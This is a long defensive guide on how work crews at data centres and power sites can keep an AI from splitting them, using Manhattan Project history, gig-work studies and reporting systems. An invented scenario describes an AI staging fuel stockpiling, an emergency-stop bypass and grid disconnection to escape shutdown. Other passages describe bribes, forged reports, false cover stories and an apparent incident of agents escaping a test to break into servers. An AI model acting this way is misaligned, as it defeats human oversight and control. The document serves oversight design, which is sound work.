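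A single transfer after a complaint proves little, but several in a row are unlikely to be chance. Suppose managers normally move two of the twelve workers each year, so a given worker has about a 1.4% chance of moving in any month. If four workers complain, the chance that three of them would move within a month by coincidence is roughly 1 in 95,000. The complaints may still have given managers a good reason for the moves, such as ending a quarrel. Until somebody outside the AI's control confirms the reason, the crew should ask for the workers to be returned to their posts and should keep them on its member list and private channel.

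## Letting workers see the plan their tasks serve

Rotation and a private channel help workers who have noticed something odd, but workers may have nothing to notice if an AI splits a harmful plan into tasks that each look harmless. In such compartmentalised work, each worker learns only what her own task requires. If one person delivers a pump and another wires it in, neither has any reason to refuse or to mention it at the monthly meeting.

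Splitting a plan also gets around agreed triggers and approval thresholds, because each task may be too minor to set off either.

### Who could sign the Szilard petition

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, compartmentalised its work. Its director, General Leslie Groves, let each worker know only what the job required, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). The museum also reports, in its account of the project's secrecy, that workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors and that nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

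At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, about 10,000 young women operated the machines that separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Managers didn't tell them what they were making, and some recalled colleagues who asked questions disappearing from their jobs, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. The women still ran the dials more efficiently than scientists did, partly because they reported problems to a supervisor instead of trying to fix them. An AI that hides its plan from its workers may therefore lose no output.

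One operator, Ruth Huddleston, was at work when she heard about the bombing. She disliked the thought that she "had a part in it", but she also felt that somebody had to do it. She might have carried on if she had known earlier, but she never had the choice.

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, knew far more. In early July 1945, with Germany defeated, he began circulating a petition to President Truman, which he toned down after colleagues criticised it. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed it.

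Szilard wanted every member of his colleagues' groups to have the chance to sign the petition. But he acknowledged in a covering letter that only people who had worked on atomic power were in a position to form an opinion (Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). Many of the project's workers didn't know that they were making a bomb, so few people at any site could consider signing.

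The physicist Eugene Wigner took a copy of Szilard's petition to Oak Ridge, where 67 people signed a version of it before military authorities stopped it from circulating. Howard Gest, who signed there and later searched the archives, counted about 150 signatures across all versions (Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*). The Oak Ridge signers worked in its research laboratory. The 10,000 machine operators had much more collective leverage, because the bomb needed the uranium they produced, but they knew too little to object. The Chicago scientists, who did know enough, had largely finished their part of the work.

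Knowing the plan was not enough either. Senior scientists at Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb, discussed their work at weekly meetings, yet the petition made no progress there. Edward Teller was supposed to circulate it, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, talked him out of it. The chemist Lilli Hornig liked the idea but thought the military had already decided.

Colleagues pressed Szilard to send the petition through official channels. He gave it to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves, and it reached the Secretary of War's office on 1 August. Truman was still abroad, and an assistant filed it as secret. According to a 1946 memo, the question had already been settled and scientists had been able to give their views through an advisory panel. Gest never expected the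 petition to change the outcome.

Nichols also sent Groves a misleading summary, in which he wrote that the papers generally supported the existing plans and cited a poll of Chicago scientists. In that poll, 15% wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way, while 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan and then another chance for Japan to surrender. Nichols later added the two figures and wrote that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. By another count of the same poll, 72% wanted a demonstration first. Both totals include the 46%, so anyone who saw only one could have misread what the scientists wanted.

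### Hired for one step

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for small jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly listed there on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which let software post a task without using the website. A person can use those channels too, and an AI can operate a website, so the figure doesn't show how many tasks AIs posted. Workers had even less information about who was hiring them, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 that used programmatic channels.

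Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abusive tasks into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | Attending job interviews under another person's professional profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following an account, with 500 places at $1 each |
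| Getting past login checks | 1 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Registering with a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link |

These add up to 35, but the paper's test of screening rules counts 51 abusive tasks, so between about a tenth and a sixth of the listings were abusive. The sample covers two weeks on a new site, and posters had filled at most a few per cent of the places on offer, so it is better evidence of what people and software tried to buy than of what workers did.

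Some of these jobs should make anyone suspicious, but the library calls better illustrate the problem at a chokepoint. A caller who confirms opening hours sees nothing wrong, and there may be nothing wrong. She sends the answer to a web address, where software apparently processes it without human review. The same system could have a thousand callers check whether particular guards were on duty, and each caller would know about only one guard. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks with only one false alarm, but rules that check each task separately would probably miss a plan made entirely of ordinary errands.

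In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers who would be guilty if an AI committed a crime this way. In one example, an AI divides the preparation of a terrorist attack into legal errands, such as hiring storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event. English law treats someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime as an "innocent agent". In an old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted only the man of murder.

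A hired worker's guilt depends mostly on what she knew. Deliberately not asking may count against her, and Krook thinks courts could eventually expect people to take reasonable care when they accept work from an AI. For now, though, the law gives a worker some reason to prefer not to see the whole plan, because if she reads a record of everyone's instructions and keeps working, she may lose the defence that she didn't know. Employers and legislators who want workers to read such a record should protect anyone who promptly raises a concern about it, even if she can't yet prove that anything is wrong.

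### What drivers learned by pooling their trips

An AI can also divide workers by paying them differently when each worker sees only her own pay. Uber's British drivers used to know that the company kept 25% of each fare. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which uses software to set the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers can't see the fare in the app, and Uber forbids them from asking passengers about it.

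Drivers used data protection law to request their records, and 258 of them pooled data on 1.5 million trips through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed the data in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. After the change, drivers still received 75% of the fare on average, as Uber maintained. But their share of individual fares ranged from less than half to more than 100%, and Uber kept a larger share of the expensive ones.

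To see why the average misleads, suppose a driver gets £9 of a £10 fare and £30 of a £50 fare. Her shares are 90% and 60%, which average 75%, but the company keeps £21 of the £60 passengers paid, or 35%. In the real data, what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%.

Binns and colleagues could follow 114 drivers from the year before the change to the year after. Average hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. Neither hours nor experience clearly explained who gained. The study can't separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes, such as more drivers competing for work, and it doesn't show that Uber deliberately favoured anyone. But a driver among the 21 who looked only at his own earnings would not have known that hourly pay had fallen for most of the others. Workers at a chokepoint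 would find it just as hard to tell that an AI was favouring them.

The records also didn't link each payment to its trip, so the researchers had to match them by time. After an apparent change to Uber's internal systems, the true fares disappeared from the data for a year. If an AI defines what the columns in a record mean, it can hide something by changing a definition.

*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool that a drivers' union in Colorado worked on with researchers. The tool pooled data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers. Organisers said it helped them pass a state transparency bill in 2024, after an earlier attempt had failed. Some of them blamed that failure on lobbyists who could cite the companies' internal data.

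The union had also wanted to investigate misleading bonus offers. It gave up because offers usually vanished after 15 to 30 seconds, often while people were driving, and nobody could safely screenshot each one. An AI could make offers the same way through an earpiece, so workers need to write offers down while they still remember them.

### What each entry holds

Each instruction has its own entry in the shared plan record, which all the workers can read. The example below is an invented entry for a fuel handler at a data centre.

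| Part of the entry | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 4117, Tuesday 09:40 | A gap in the numbers means that an entry is missing |
| Instruction, in its original words | "Raise the diesel reserve to 600 tonnes by Thursday noon" | A summary can change the meaning |
| Recipient | Fuel handler, day crew | Others know whom to ask |
| Stated purpose | Cold weather next week | Workers can compare it with the purposes given to others |
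| Expected result | Reserve back to 200 tonnes by 1 March | Somebody can check later whether it happened |
| Physical change | Reserve rises from 200 to 600 tonnes | Readers can find everything that affects fuel |
| Reward, threat or promise | Double pay for the shift | Private offers become visible |

The AI files a copy of each instruction in a shared log, and the worker separately writes down what she was told. If the two differ, either she misheard or the AI told her something it was hiding from the other workers. Anyone can add an entry to the log but nobody can edit or delete one, so a correction is a new entry that cites the old entry's number.

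At the end of each shift, two workers from different crews print the new entries and sign them. The outside keeper, who already holds the crew's member list, stores another copy off site. Every worker receives the entries without asking, because a request could mark her as inquisitive. Szilard had reason to worry about that, since Groves was looking for evidence against him on the day Szilard wrote his covering letter, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. The crew should also go through the important entries together at the start of a shift, so that each person knows the others have seen them.

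An offer to one worker must appear in the record, where all the others can see it, by the end of her shift. If the AI gives someone a week off to care for a sick parent, the entry should mention the week off but not the illness.

A worker who takes a bribe won't write it down, so this rule depends on the workers who refuse. Suppose the AI needs three approvals, and each worker it approaches has an independent 70% chance of reporting the offer. The chance that none of the three reports it is 2.7%. If each has a 30% chance of reporting, that rises to 34%. Crews can encourage reporting by making it quick and by never punishing someone who hesitated for a few hours first.

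### Checking the record against the site

Workers also need to check that the entries are true. Suppose the site starts with 200 tonnes of diesel, the supplier's delivery slips add up to 500, and the generators burn 100. The tanks should then hold 600 tonnes. If someone lowers a measuring stick into them and finds 450, the other 150 tonnes went elsewhere or never arrived. The slips should come directly from the supplier, since an AI that runs the accounts could alter the site's copies.

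The crew can cross-check electricity in a similar way, by comparing the site's own meter with the grid company's bill. For repairs, someone from another crew can inspect the part the AI reported as broken. Nobody has time to check everything, so each week the crew should check a few entries drawn by lot, plus every entry that affects fuel, power, communications or the means of shutting the site down.

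### Three reasonable orders

This invented data centre normally runs on grid power. Its diesel generators burn 100 tonnes a day at full load, so the usual reserve of 200 tonnes lasts two days. The owner's office in another city has an emergency stop that can shut down the whole site, including the generators. Over three days the AI gives these orders:

| Worker | Order | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
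| Fuel handler, Tuesday | Raise the diesel reserve to 600 tonnes by Thursday noon | Cold weather next week |
| Maintenance foreman, Wednesday | Bypass the owner's emergency stop on Thursday evening | A relay is faulty and the new part will take four weeks |
| Dispatcher, who chooses the site's power source, Thursday morning | At 22:00, switch to the generators and turn off customers' servers, cutting the load to a fifth | Generator test |

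Each worker has a good reason to comply, because sites fill their tanks before cold weather, faulty relays can cause false shutdowns, and generators need testing. If each worker compared only their own orders with the agreed triggers, the foreman might pause, but the other two probably wouldn't.

Anyone who reads the entries together can work out what state the site will be in on Thursday night. At a fifth of the load, the generators will burn 20 tonnes a day, so 600 tonnes will last 30 days. The site will no longer need the grid, and the owner will have no way to shut it down remotely, so the AI's own computing could run for a month without anyone outside being able to stop it.

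A careful manager preparing for winter might have given the same three orders, so the pattern doesn't prove bad intent. The crew can ask for changes that would cause little trouble if the stated purposes were true. For example, the dispatcher could postpone the test until the relay arrives. The foreman could test the relay himself and, if it is faulty, post someone beside the manual stop with a direct line to the owner. If the AI rejects every alternative, the crew has good reason to refuse the bypass and take the matter to an outside reviewer.

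### Secrets that outsiders could use

Security managers would object, with good reason, that knowing which night the emergency stop will be out of service would help a saboteur. Military authorities at Oak Ridge stopped the petition because it implied that the project had a usable bomb, and the text did say that atomic bombs were in the hands of the Army.

A worker can understand the plan without much of the detail that would help an attacker. She needs to know that the owner will lose the emergency stop for four weeks, but not which cabinet holds the relay or what code opens it. Those details can go in a restricted annex. Keeping them from workers protects the site only against outsiders, because an AI that gave the instructions already knows them.

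Some entries will still be sensitive. Suppose a chokepoint has 42 people, each with a 1% chance of leaking an entry in a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 34%. If only five delegates can read the entry, the chance falls to about 5%, but an AI then has to win over or deceive only five people. A site could let delegates read the most sensitive entries in full and show everyone else only the physical effects of those entries.

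A person, not the AI, must decide what to withhold and sign for the decision. Each hidden entry still shows its number, its recipient and the date its restriction ends, so workers can at least count the hidden entries. Szilard guessed that a test of the bomb was near because the project suddenly banned telephone calls to Los Alamos from Chicago and Oak Ridge. Similarly, a week with 15 hidden entries instead of the usual two would give a crew a reason to ask questions.

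### Too many entries to read

If 12 workers each receive 20 instructions a day, the record grows by 240 entries. These can form about 2.3 million groups of three, too many for anyone to search for dangerous combinations by comparing entries directly.

The condition of the site is easier to track. A board in each control room could show the current answers to a few questions about it, and workers would update the board whenever an instruction would change an answer.

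| Question | Before the three orders | After them |
|---|---|---|
| How many days could the site run without new supplies? | 2 | 30 |
| How many people or offices outside could shut it down within an hour? | 1 | 0 |
| How many independent channels connect the crews? | 2 | 2 |

The crew can set limits in advance and treat any instruction that would cross one as an agreed trigger. For example, they could require that at least one outside shutdown switch always remain. That limit would have stopped the bypass on Wednesday, before the dispatcher received any order.

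The board works only if people put instructions in the right category. Suppose 12 of the 240 daily entries affect the board, and the AI disguises three more as routine. If a worker reads a random 20 of the 228 entries labeled routine, she has a 24% chance of finding at least one of the three. If the AI does this every day and she checks every day, the chance rises to 86% over seven days. Another developer's AI could help sort the entries, but people should still draw the random sample themselves, since the two AIs might make the same mistakes or cooperate.

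### A false plan that fits together

An AI that knows workers will compare their instructions can invent a consistent false plan. It could tell all three workers in the example that the site was preparing for a storm, give each a role that fits the story, and schedule deliveries to match. Reading the entries side by side would then make the false plan more convincing.

Physical checks catch false factual claims, such as a report of fuel that never arrived or of a fault in a relay that works. They are much less effective against a false motive, because 600 tonnes of diesel look the same whatever they are for. Comparing results with the AI's predictions helps somewhat. If the AI says that the reserve will return to 200 tonnes by 1 March and it doesn't, the crew has some reason to doubt the explanation. After several such misses, workers should stop accepting stated purposes without outside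 confirmation.

A patient AI could also give true explanations for years and lie only once, and its good record would make the lie easier to believe. The limits on the board should therefore apply however good the explanation is, and only people outside the AI's control should be able to grant exceptions. Workers who refuse to let the last outside switch go out of service don't have to decide whether the AI is lying about the storm. However, the limits only protect against dangers that somebody thought to put on the board.

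## Reporting paths that do not pass through the AI

A crew that refuses to bypass the last outside shutdown switch also needs a way to warn someone with authority over the site without going through the AI. Software already runs parts of many companies' reporting systems, so a worker who uses the most convenient form may be sending her warning to the AI she is worried about.

### Following one warning

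In the hypothetical data centre, the AI has ordered the maintenance foreman to bypass the owner's emergency stop on Thursday evening. On Wednesday, the foreman reads the shared plan record and decides to warn an outside reviewer.

He writes, "After Thursday nobody outside can switch us off," and asks the assistant on his work tablet to tidy up the English. The assistant changes it to "Query about the timing of relay maintenance." The new version isn't false, but a busy reviewer would leave it until next week. The AI could also interfere with the report after he sends it.

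| Step | What an AI could do | How to keep it out |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Soften the wording, or recognise the author's style | He writes by hand, or tells a person who reads it back to him |
| Intake | Delay or lose the report | A person gives him a dated receipt |
| Triage | Rank the report as routine | Two people read his original words |
| Inquiry | Write the site's answers to the reviewer's questions | The reviewer sends someone to test the relay |
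| Reply | Forge a reassuring answer | A person calls him, repeats his concern and gives an agreed code word |

An anonymous report would still point to him if he were the only person who knew about the bypass. The whole crew has read the entry in the shared plan record, so any of them could have reported the bypass, which makes him somewhat harder to identify.

### A recipient that cannot punish

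On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), the newsletter of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

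The FAA set up ASRS in response, and it opened in April 1976. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA realised people wouldn't trust a reporting system run by the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore pays for the system and NASA runs it. Anyone can report online or post a paper form.

Two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA then stamps the date and time on the strip that has the reporter's name, returns it, and destroys the original report. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it. NASA couldn't order Los Angeles airport to act, but after one alert the airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather.

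The rules on punishment are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA does not ask NASA for reports that would identify anyone, and it may not use reports as evidence in enforcement, except for those about crimes or accidents. It can still learn of a violation in another way. In that case it will not fine the reporter or suspend her certificate, provided that:

- the violation was unintentional;
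- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days.

NASA normally keeps no copy of the strip, so the returned strip is her proof. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own rules on punishment.

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million, NASA reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one alert for every 250 reports. In 2023 it received 408 reports per working day. If two analysts read each report and each spent five minutes on it, the first reading would take 68 hours of work a day, or about nine full-time staff. A reporting office therefore doesn't need an AI to do its first reading just because it receives many reports.

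ASRS is too slow for the foreman, because his warning might still be unread when the bypass goes ahead. Its exception for crimes would also expose some of the most important witnesses. A worker who reports that an AI tried to bribe her may be describing a crime, and NASA forwards such reports to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. A chokepoint scheme should withhold a witness's name unless a court demands it.

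The immunity could also cover people who broke a rule on purpose, whom ASRS does not protect. If a worker who took a bribe could keep her job by confessing before the action went ahead, the AI would have to allow for the risk that anyone it paid might take the money and report the bribe.

Airlines may also forward copies of reports from their internal systems to NASA. An AI running such a system could change the text before NASA saw it, so workers should send their reports directly to NASA.

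### A recipient that can investigate

The NRC takes concerns directly from nuclear workers and can investigate them. It calls these concerns allegations, meaning unverified claims that something is improper or inadequate. Under the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), a worker can raise one with any NRC employee in person or by phone, email or letter. The employee should pass it to an allegation coordinator within five days, and a review board normally meets within 30 days to decide how to check it. The agency responds immediately if the matter is urgent enough.

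The NRC also normally writes to the worker within 30 days, restating the concern. The foreman could then see whether his warning had arrived unaltered, though far too late for Thursday. The agency aims to finish simple cases within six months, according to its *Backgrounder on Allegations*, and then tells the worker what it concluded.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* explains that inspectors who check an allegation usually don't know who made it. A worker who stays anonymous can agree on a code phrase with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so that staff recognise her if she calls again. But the NRC warns workers that it may have to reveal their names, for example because of a court order or an urgent danger. It always names the worker when it investigates retaliation, because it can't ask an employer about a firing without saying who was fired.

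An inquiry into a worker's warning could alert a hostile AI to it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission often asks a plant's owner for information about an allegation. The watchdog group POGO argued in a letter to the agency that it should investigate most allegations itself, partly because asking the owner risks identifying the worker who raised the concern. If an AI handled the owner's correspondence, it would learn of the warning from the agency's request and could write the reply.

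NRC rules forbid employers to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns, and the agency can take enforcement action against employers who do. But it can't reinstate a worker who was fired. To get her job back, she must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, under the same Section 211 that protects some refusals to work. The NRC may also offer mediation. It made 18 offers in 2024, and eight led to an agreement to mediate, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. By the end of April 2025 it had not confirmed any of the retaliation claims from 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. A worker who loses her job for reporting could therefore wait a year or more for help, so a crew might want a fund that pays her in the meantime.

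### Routes made for AI

The EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, has a tool for whistleblowers. People can stay anonymous while they send documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that they should hear back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, about what the office has done. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation.

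The tool is for people with a professional connection to companies that provide general-purpose models, or to AI systems that the office supervises. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* says the tool covers reports about companies that use those systems as well as their providers. A technician at a model developer's data centre would probably qualify, but a power-station operator whose employer only buys software might not. She could use the office's separate complaints tool, which is open to anyone but requires a name and contact details (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

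California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects a narrower group. Its protections cover employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers may not stop these employees from making protected disclosures, including to the state's attorney general, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The definition fits a laboratory's safety researcher much better than an electrician who maintains the laboratory's cooling pumps, and it leaves out people who work for a power company. The law also provides a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as CalMatters notes. The electrician could use that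 route, but without SB 53's protection for employees.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, could reach further. It would protect people "developing and deploying AI", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A grid company that uses an AI to direct its crews might count as deploying it. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, senators introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in mid-2026.

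| Route | Could the data-centre foreman use it? | Main gap for him |
|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower tool | Probably, if he works for the model's developer | Feedback may take three months |
| EU complaints tool | Yes, for a suspected breach of the AI Act | He must give his name |
| SB 53 employee protection | Probably not | His job isn't to manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
| California public reporting | Yes, if the event counts as a critical safety incident | It doesn't make him a covered employee |
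| Proposed federal act | Possibly | It isn't law |

These routes all cover AI incidents or breaches of a law. The foreman's order to bypass a relay may be neither, at least until something goes wrong. Nuclear workers have the better-established route, but only for nuclear safety. Until legislators fill the gap, a data centre or grid company would have to name an outside reviewer itself and promise in its employment contracts not to punish anyone for contacting that reviewer.

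### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

In October 2026 Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers at OpenAI, said the company had fired them. Over the summer OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the break-in.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he believed the company had really fired him for warning that it was becoming harder to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual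 property, which he denies.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said there was a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, but did not specify it. The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it never fires anyone for that. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

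Outsiders can't judge from these accounts who is right. The researchers' colleagues know that the three lost their jobs in a dispute over outside contact, but not which message or document was the violation. An employee who wants to be safe can only contact outsiders less, even when the contact is part of her job. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Wang warned that others could be next "without being told why". Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the same fear. The evidence for this fear is the researchers' own account, and nobody has published figures showing whether staff now raise fewer concerns.

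The NRC uses the term "chilling effect" when people come to believe that their employer suppresses or discourages safety concerns. By that definition, even a justified dismissal can have a chilling effect if the reasons stay secret.

An AI could create such a dispute deliberately. If the foreman photographs the relay cabinet for the reviewer, he gathers evidence but may also break a site security rule. The AI that keeps the access logs could report the photograph without mentioning the bypass. The crew and the employer should therefore agree in writing, before any dispute, on what workers may send to the reviewer. If the employer wants to dismiss someone who has reported in the past year, the reviewer should first see the evidence, including any records that the AI didn't keep. The reviewer can then tell the crew whether the employer has a valid reason other than the report, without revealing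 company secrets.

### Names, recipients and deadlines

A worker can report anonymously or confidentially, by giving her name to someone who promises to protect it. Anonymity protects her even if the recipient is dishonest, but it can make a report useless. In 2024 a worker at the Quad Cities nuclear plant in Illinois anonymously told the NRC that people there were afraid to raise concerns, and the NRC found the complaint too vague to evaluate. The EU's two-way inbox reduces this problem by letting the office ask for details. A chokepoint worker could instead give her name to one person, such as a union lawyer, who questions her and passes on the report without her name. The lawyer can later prove that she reported before any retaliation by her employer.

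Relying on a single recipient for reports is risky even if it is a good one, because it can lose staff or independence. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told senators the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that the White House now also reviews all of the agency's draft rules.

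Suppose each recipient has a 20% chance of failing to act on an urgent report, perhaps because it is understaffed or under political pressure. If three recipients fail independently, there is a 0.8% chance that all of them fail. But if each has a 2% chance of leaking the reporter's name, telling all three raises the chance of a leak to about 6%. They may also fail together if they all use the same AI to sort their mail, and each may assume that another is handling the report. It seems better to put one recipient in charge and bring in the others only if that one doesn't answer.

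The foreman might phone the first reviewer at 15:00 on Wednesday and give a copy of his warning to the crew's outside keeper, who starts a clock. If nobody has repeated his concern back to him by 19:00, the keeper calls the second reviewer, and if there is still no answer by 07:00 on Thursday, she calls the third. The bypass stays paused until one of them answers, so the AI gains nothing by blocking the calls. An automatic acknowledgement doesn't stop the clock, because the AI could have sent it. The keeper only has to judge whether a person has answered, not whether the foreman is right.

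A pause without a time limit would let anyone block an action by making a report. If none of the three reviewers answers, the owner's most senior manager on duty could decide in person, after someone tests the relay by hand. The manager would sign the decision, and the crew would keep a copy.

### Telling the rest of the crew

The NRC tells a worker who makes an allegation what it found, but normally doesn't tell her colleagues that anyone complained. This protects her, but it also means that a colleague who has the rest of the evidence may never come forward. In rare cases, the NRC can announce that an inspection follows an allegation, partly so that others at the site can add what they know. It first discusses this with the worker and normally won't go ahead if she objects.

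A chokepoint crew could post short notices in both control rooms. A notice might give the number of the disputed entry in the shared plan record, the reviewer's name and the date an answer is due. This makes the objection common knowledge. The crew then posts the answer next to the notice, even if the reviewer found nothing wrong.

The AI also learns from a notice that someone has reported it, so before the notice goes up, the reviewer should secure fuel readings, meter records and anything else the AI could alter. If the report concerns a private offer that only one person received, even a vague notice could identify her. In that case the crew could publish only a count every three months, such as "four reports, three answered".

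### False reports and floods

The NRC substantiated about 22% of reactor-related concerns between 2020 and 2024. The rest weren't necessarily false, because a concern can be true but impossible to prove, and even a mistaken concern can be reasonable. A crew that punished everyone whose report wasn't substantiated would soon hear only from people with proof, and the foreman has none on Wednesday afternoon. Only people who knowingly lie should be punished.

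NASA doesn't verify ASRS reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. That does little harm when a report leads to an alert that somebody else will check. But as with the agreed triggers, a report shouldn't be able to shut down a plant by itself, so the foreman's report only keeps one action on hold while the reviewer investigates.

An AI could also bury a true report under false ones. The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, and a language model could write that many plausible complaints in an afternoon. Suppose a reviewer can examine 10 reports a day and an AI sends 1,000 fakes. If she examines them in random order, a real report among them will wait about 50 days on average.

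A site can keep its workers' reports apart from a flood of other reports without asking for names. The outside keeper prints two random codes on each of 12 cards, seals the cards in identical envelopes and lets the workers draw them from a box. The reviewer has a list of valid codes but doesn't know who holds which. Reports with a valid code go to the front of the queue. Each code works once, so at most 24 reports can go there before the next draw. If the AI bribes one worker, it gets only two codes. A worker who has used both codes can still report through the keeper, who knows her in person.

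Reports without codes still need some attention, because they may come from a contractor or a delivery driver. The reviewer can read a random sample of them. If an AI sorts these reports, people should draw the sample from the original messages, not the AI's summaries.

### When reports stop coming

A fall in safety reports, which managers like to see, may only mean that people have stopped reporting. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for American charter operators, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) listed several possible explanations, including winter weather early in the year, better safety and lower participation. AIN (2025) suggested that lower participation might be the more likely explanation, because reports to ASRS had stayed high. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* gives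 2,079 reports for the whole year. That works out at about 168 a month in the second half, so the decline did not continue past June.

A rise in reports can also be a bad sign. Allegations to the NRC from people at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. That June, inspectors interviewed 12 people from four departments and concluded that workers there felt free to raise concerns. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in operations, a department the first interviews hadn't covered. It found that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns to their bosses. The NRC suggests that this may have contributed to the rise in allegations, which operators could make without going through their managers.

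Allegations about Saint Lucie from all outside sources then fell from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. The drop could be good news, because follow-up inspectors found no new problems in March 2025. But the count would also have fallen if workers had given up on the NRC too.

When reports are rare, silence is hard to interpret. The typical American reactor site produced three allegations from its own workers in 2024. At that rate, a site has about a 22% chance of going six months without one, even if nothing has changed. A crew that normally sends two reports a month has under a 2% chance of two silent months in a row. Crews should therefore encourage reports about minor things, such as a sticking valve or a confusing instruction, partly because frequent reporting makes an unusual silence easier to notice.

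When reports stop, the crew can first check whether there is simply less work to report on. Reports to ASRS fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. If the AI is giving as many instructions as ever but the reports have stopped, the keeper can send a harmless test report through the normal route and check that it arrives with its wording unchanged. If it does, she should visit the workers and ask them, away from the AI, what they have decided not to report.

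## Testing whether the group holds, and judging how long the protection lasts

Even with a private channel, a fair rota, a shared plan record and three outside reviewers, a crew may not know how it would respond to a real attempt to divide it. Drills can show this before an emergency. The crew has to repeat them because people forget what they practised, and the AI may become more persuasive or less dependent on the crew.

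### Five tests for a crew of twelve

The pass marks below are illustrative.

| Test | What happens | What the keeper measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private offer | Each worker gets a fake offer in return for an approval | Workers who report it by the end of the shift | 9 of 12 |
| Contradictory instructions | The two control rooms get orders that can't both be right | Time until the rooms discover the conflict | 20 minutes |
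| Lost network | Someone disconnects the company's phones and data network without warning | Time until workers have compared notes | 10 of 12 within four hours, all within a day |
| Ordinary requests | Five workers vote on each of 40 legitimate requests over a year | Votes to refuse without a good reason | At most 10 of 200 |
| No AI | The crew runs the plant by itself for 72 hours | Time to reach stable manual control, and breaches of safety limits | 30 minutes, and no breaches |

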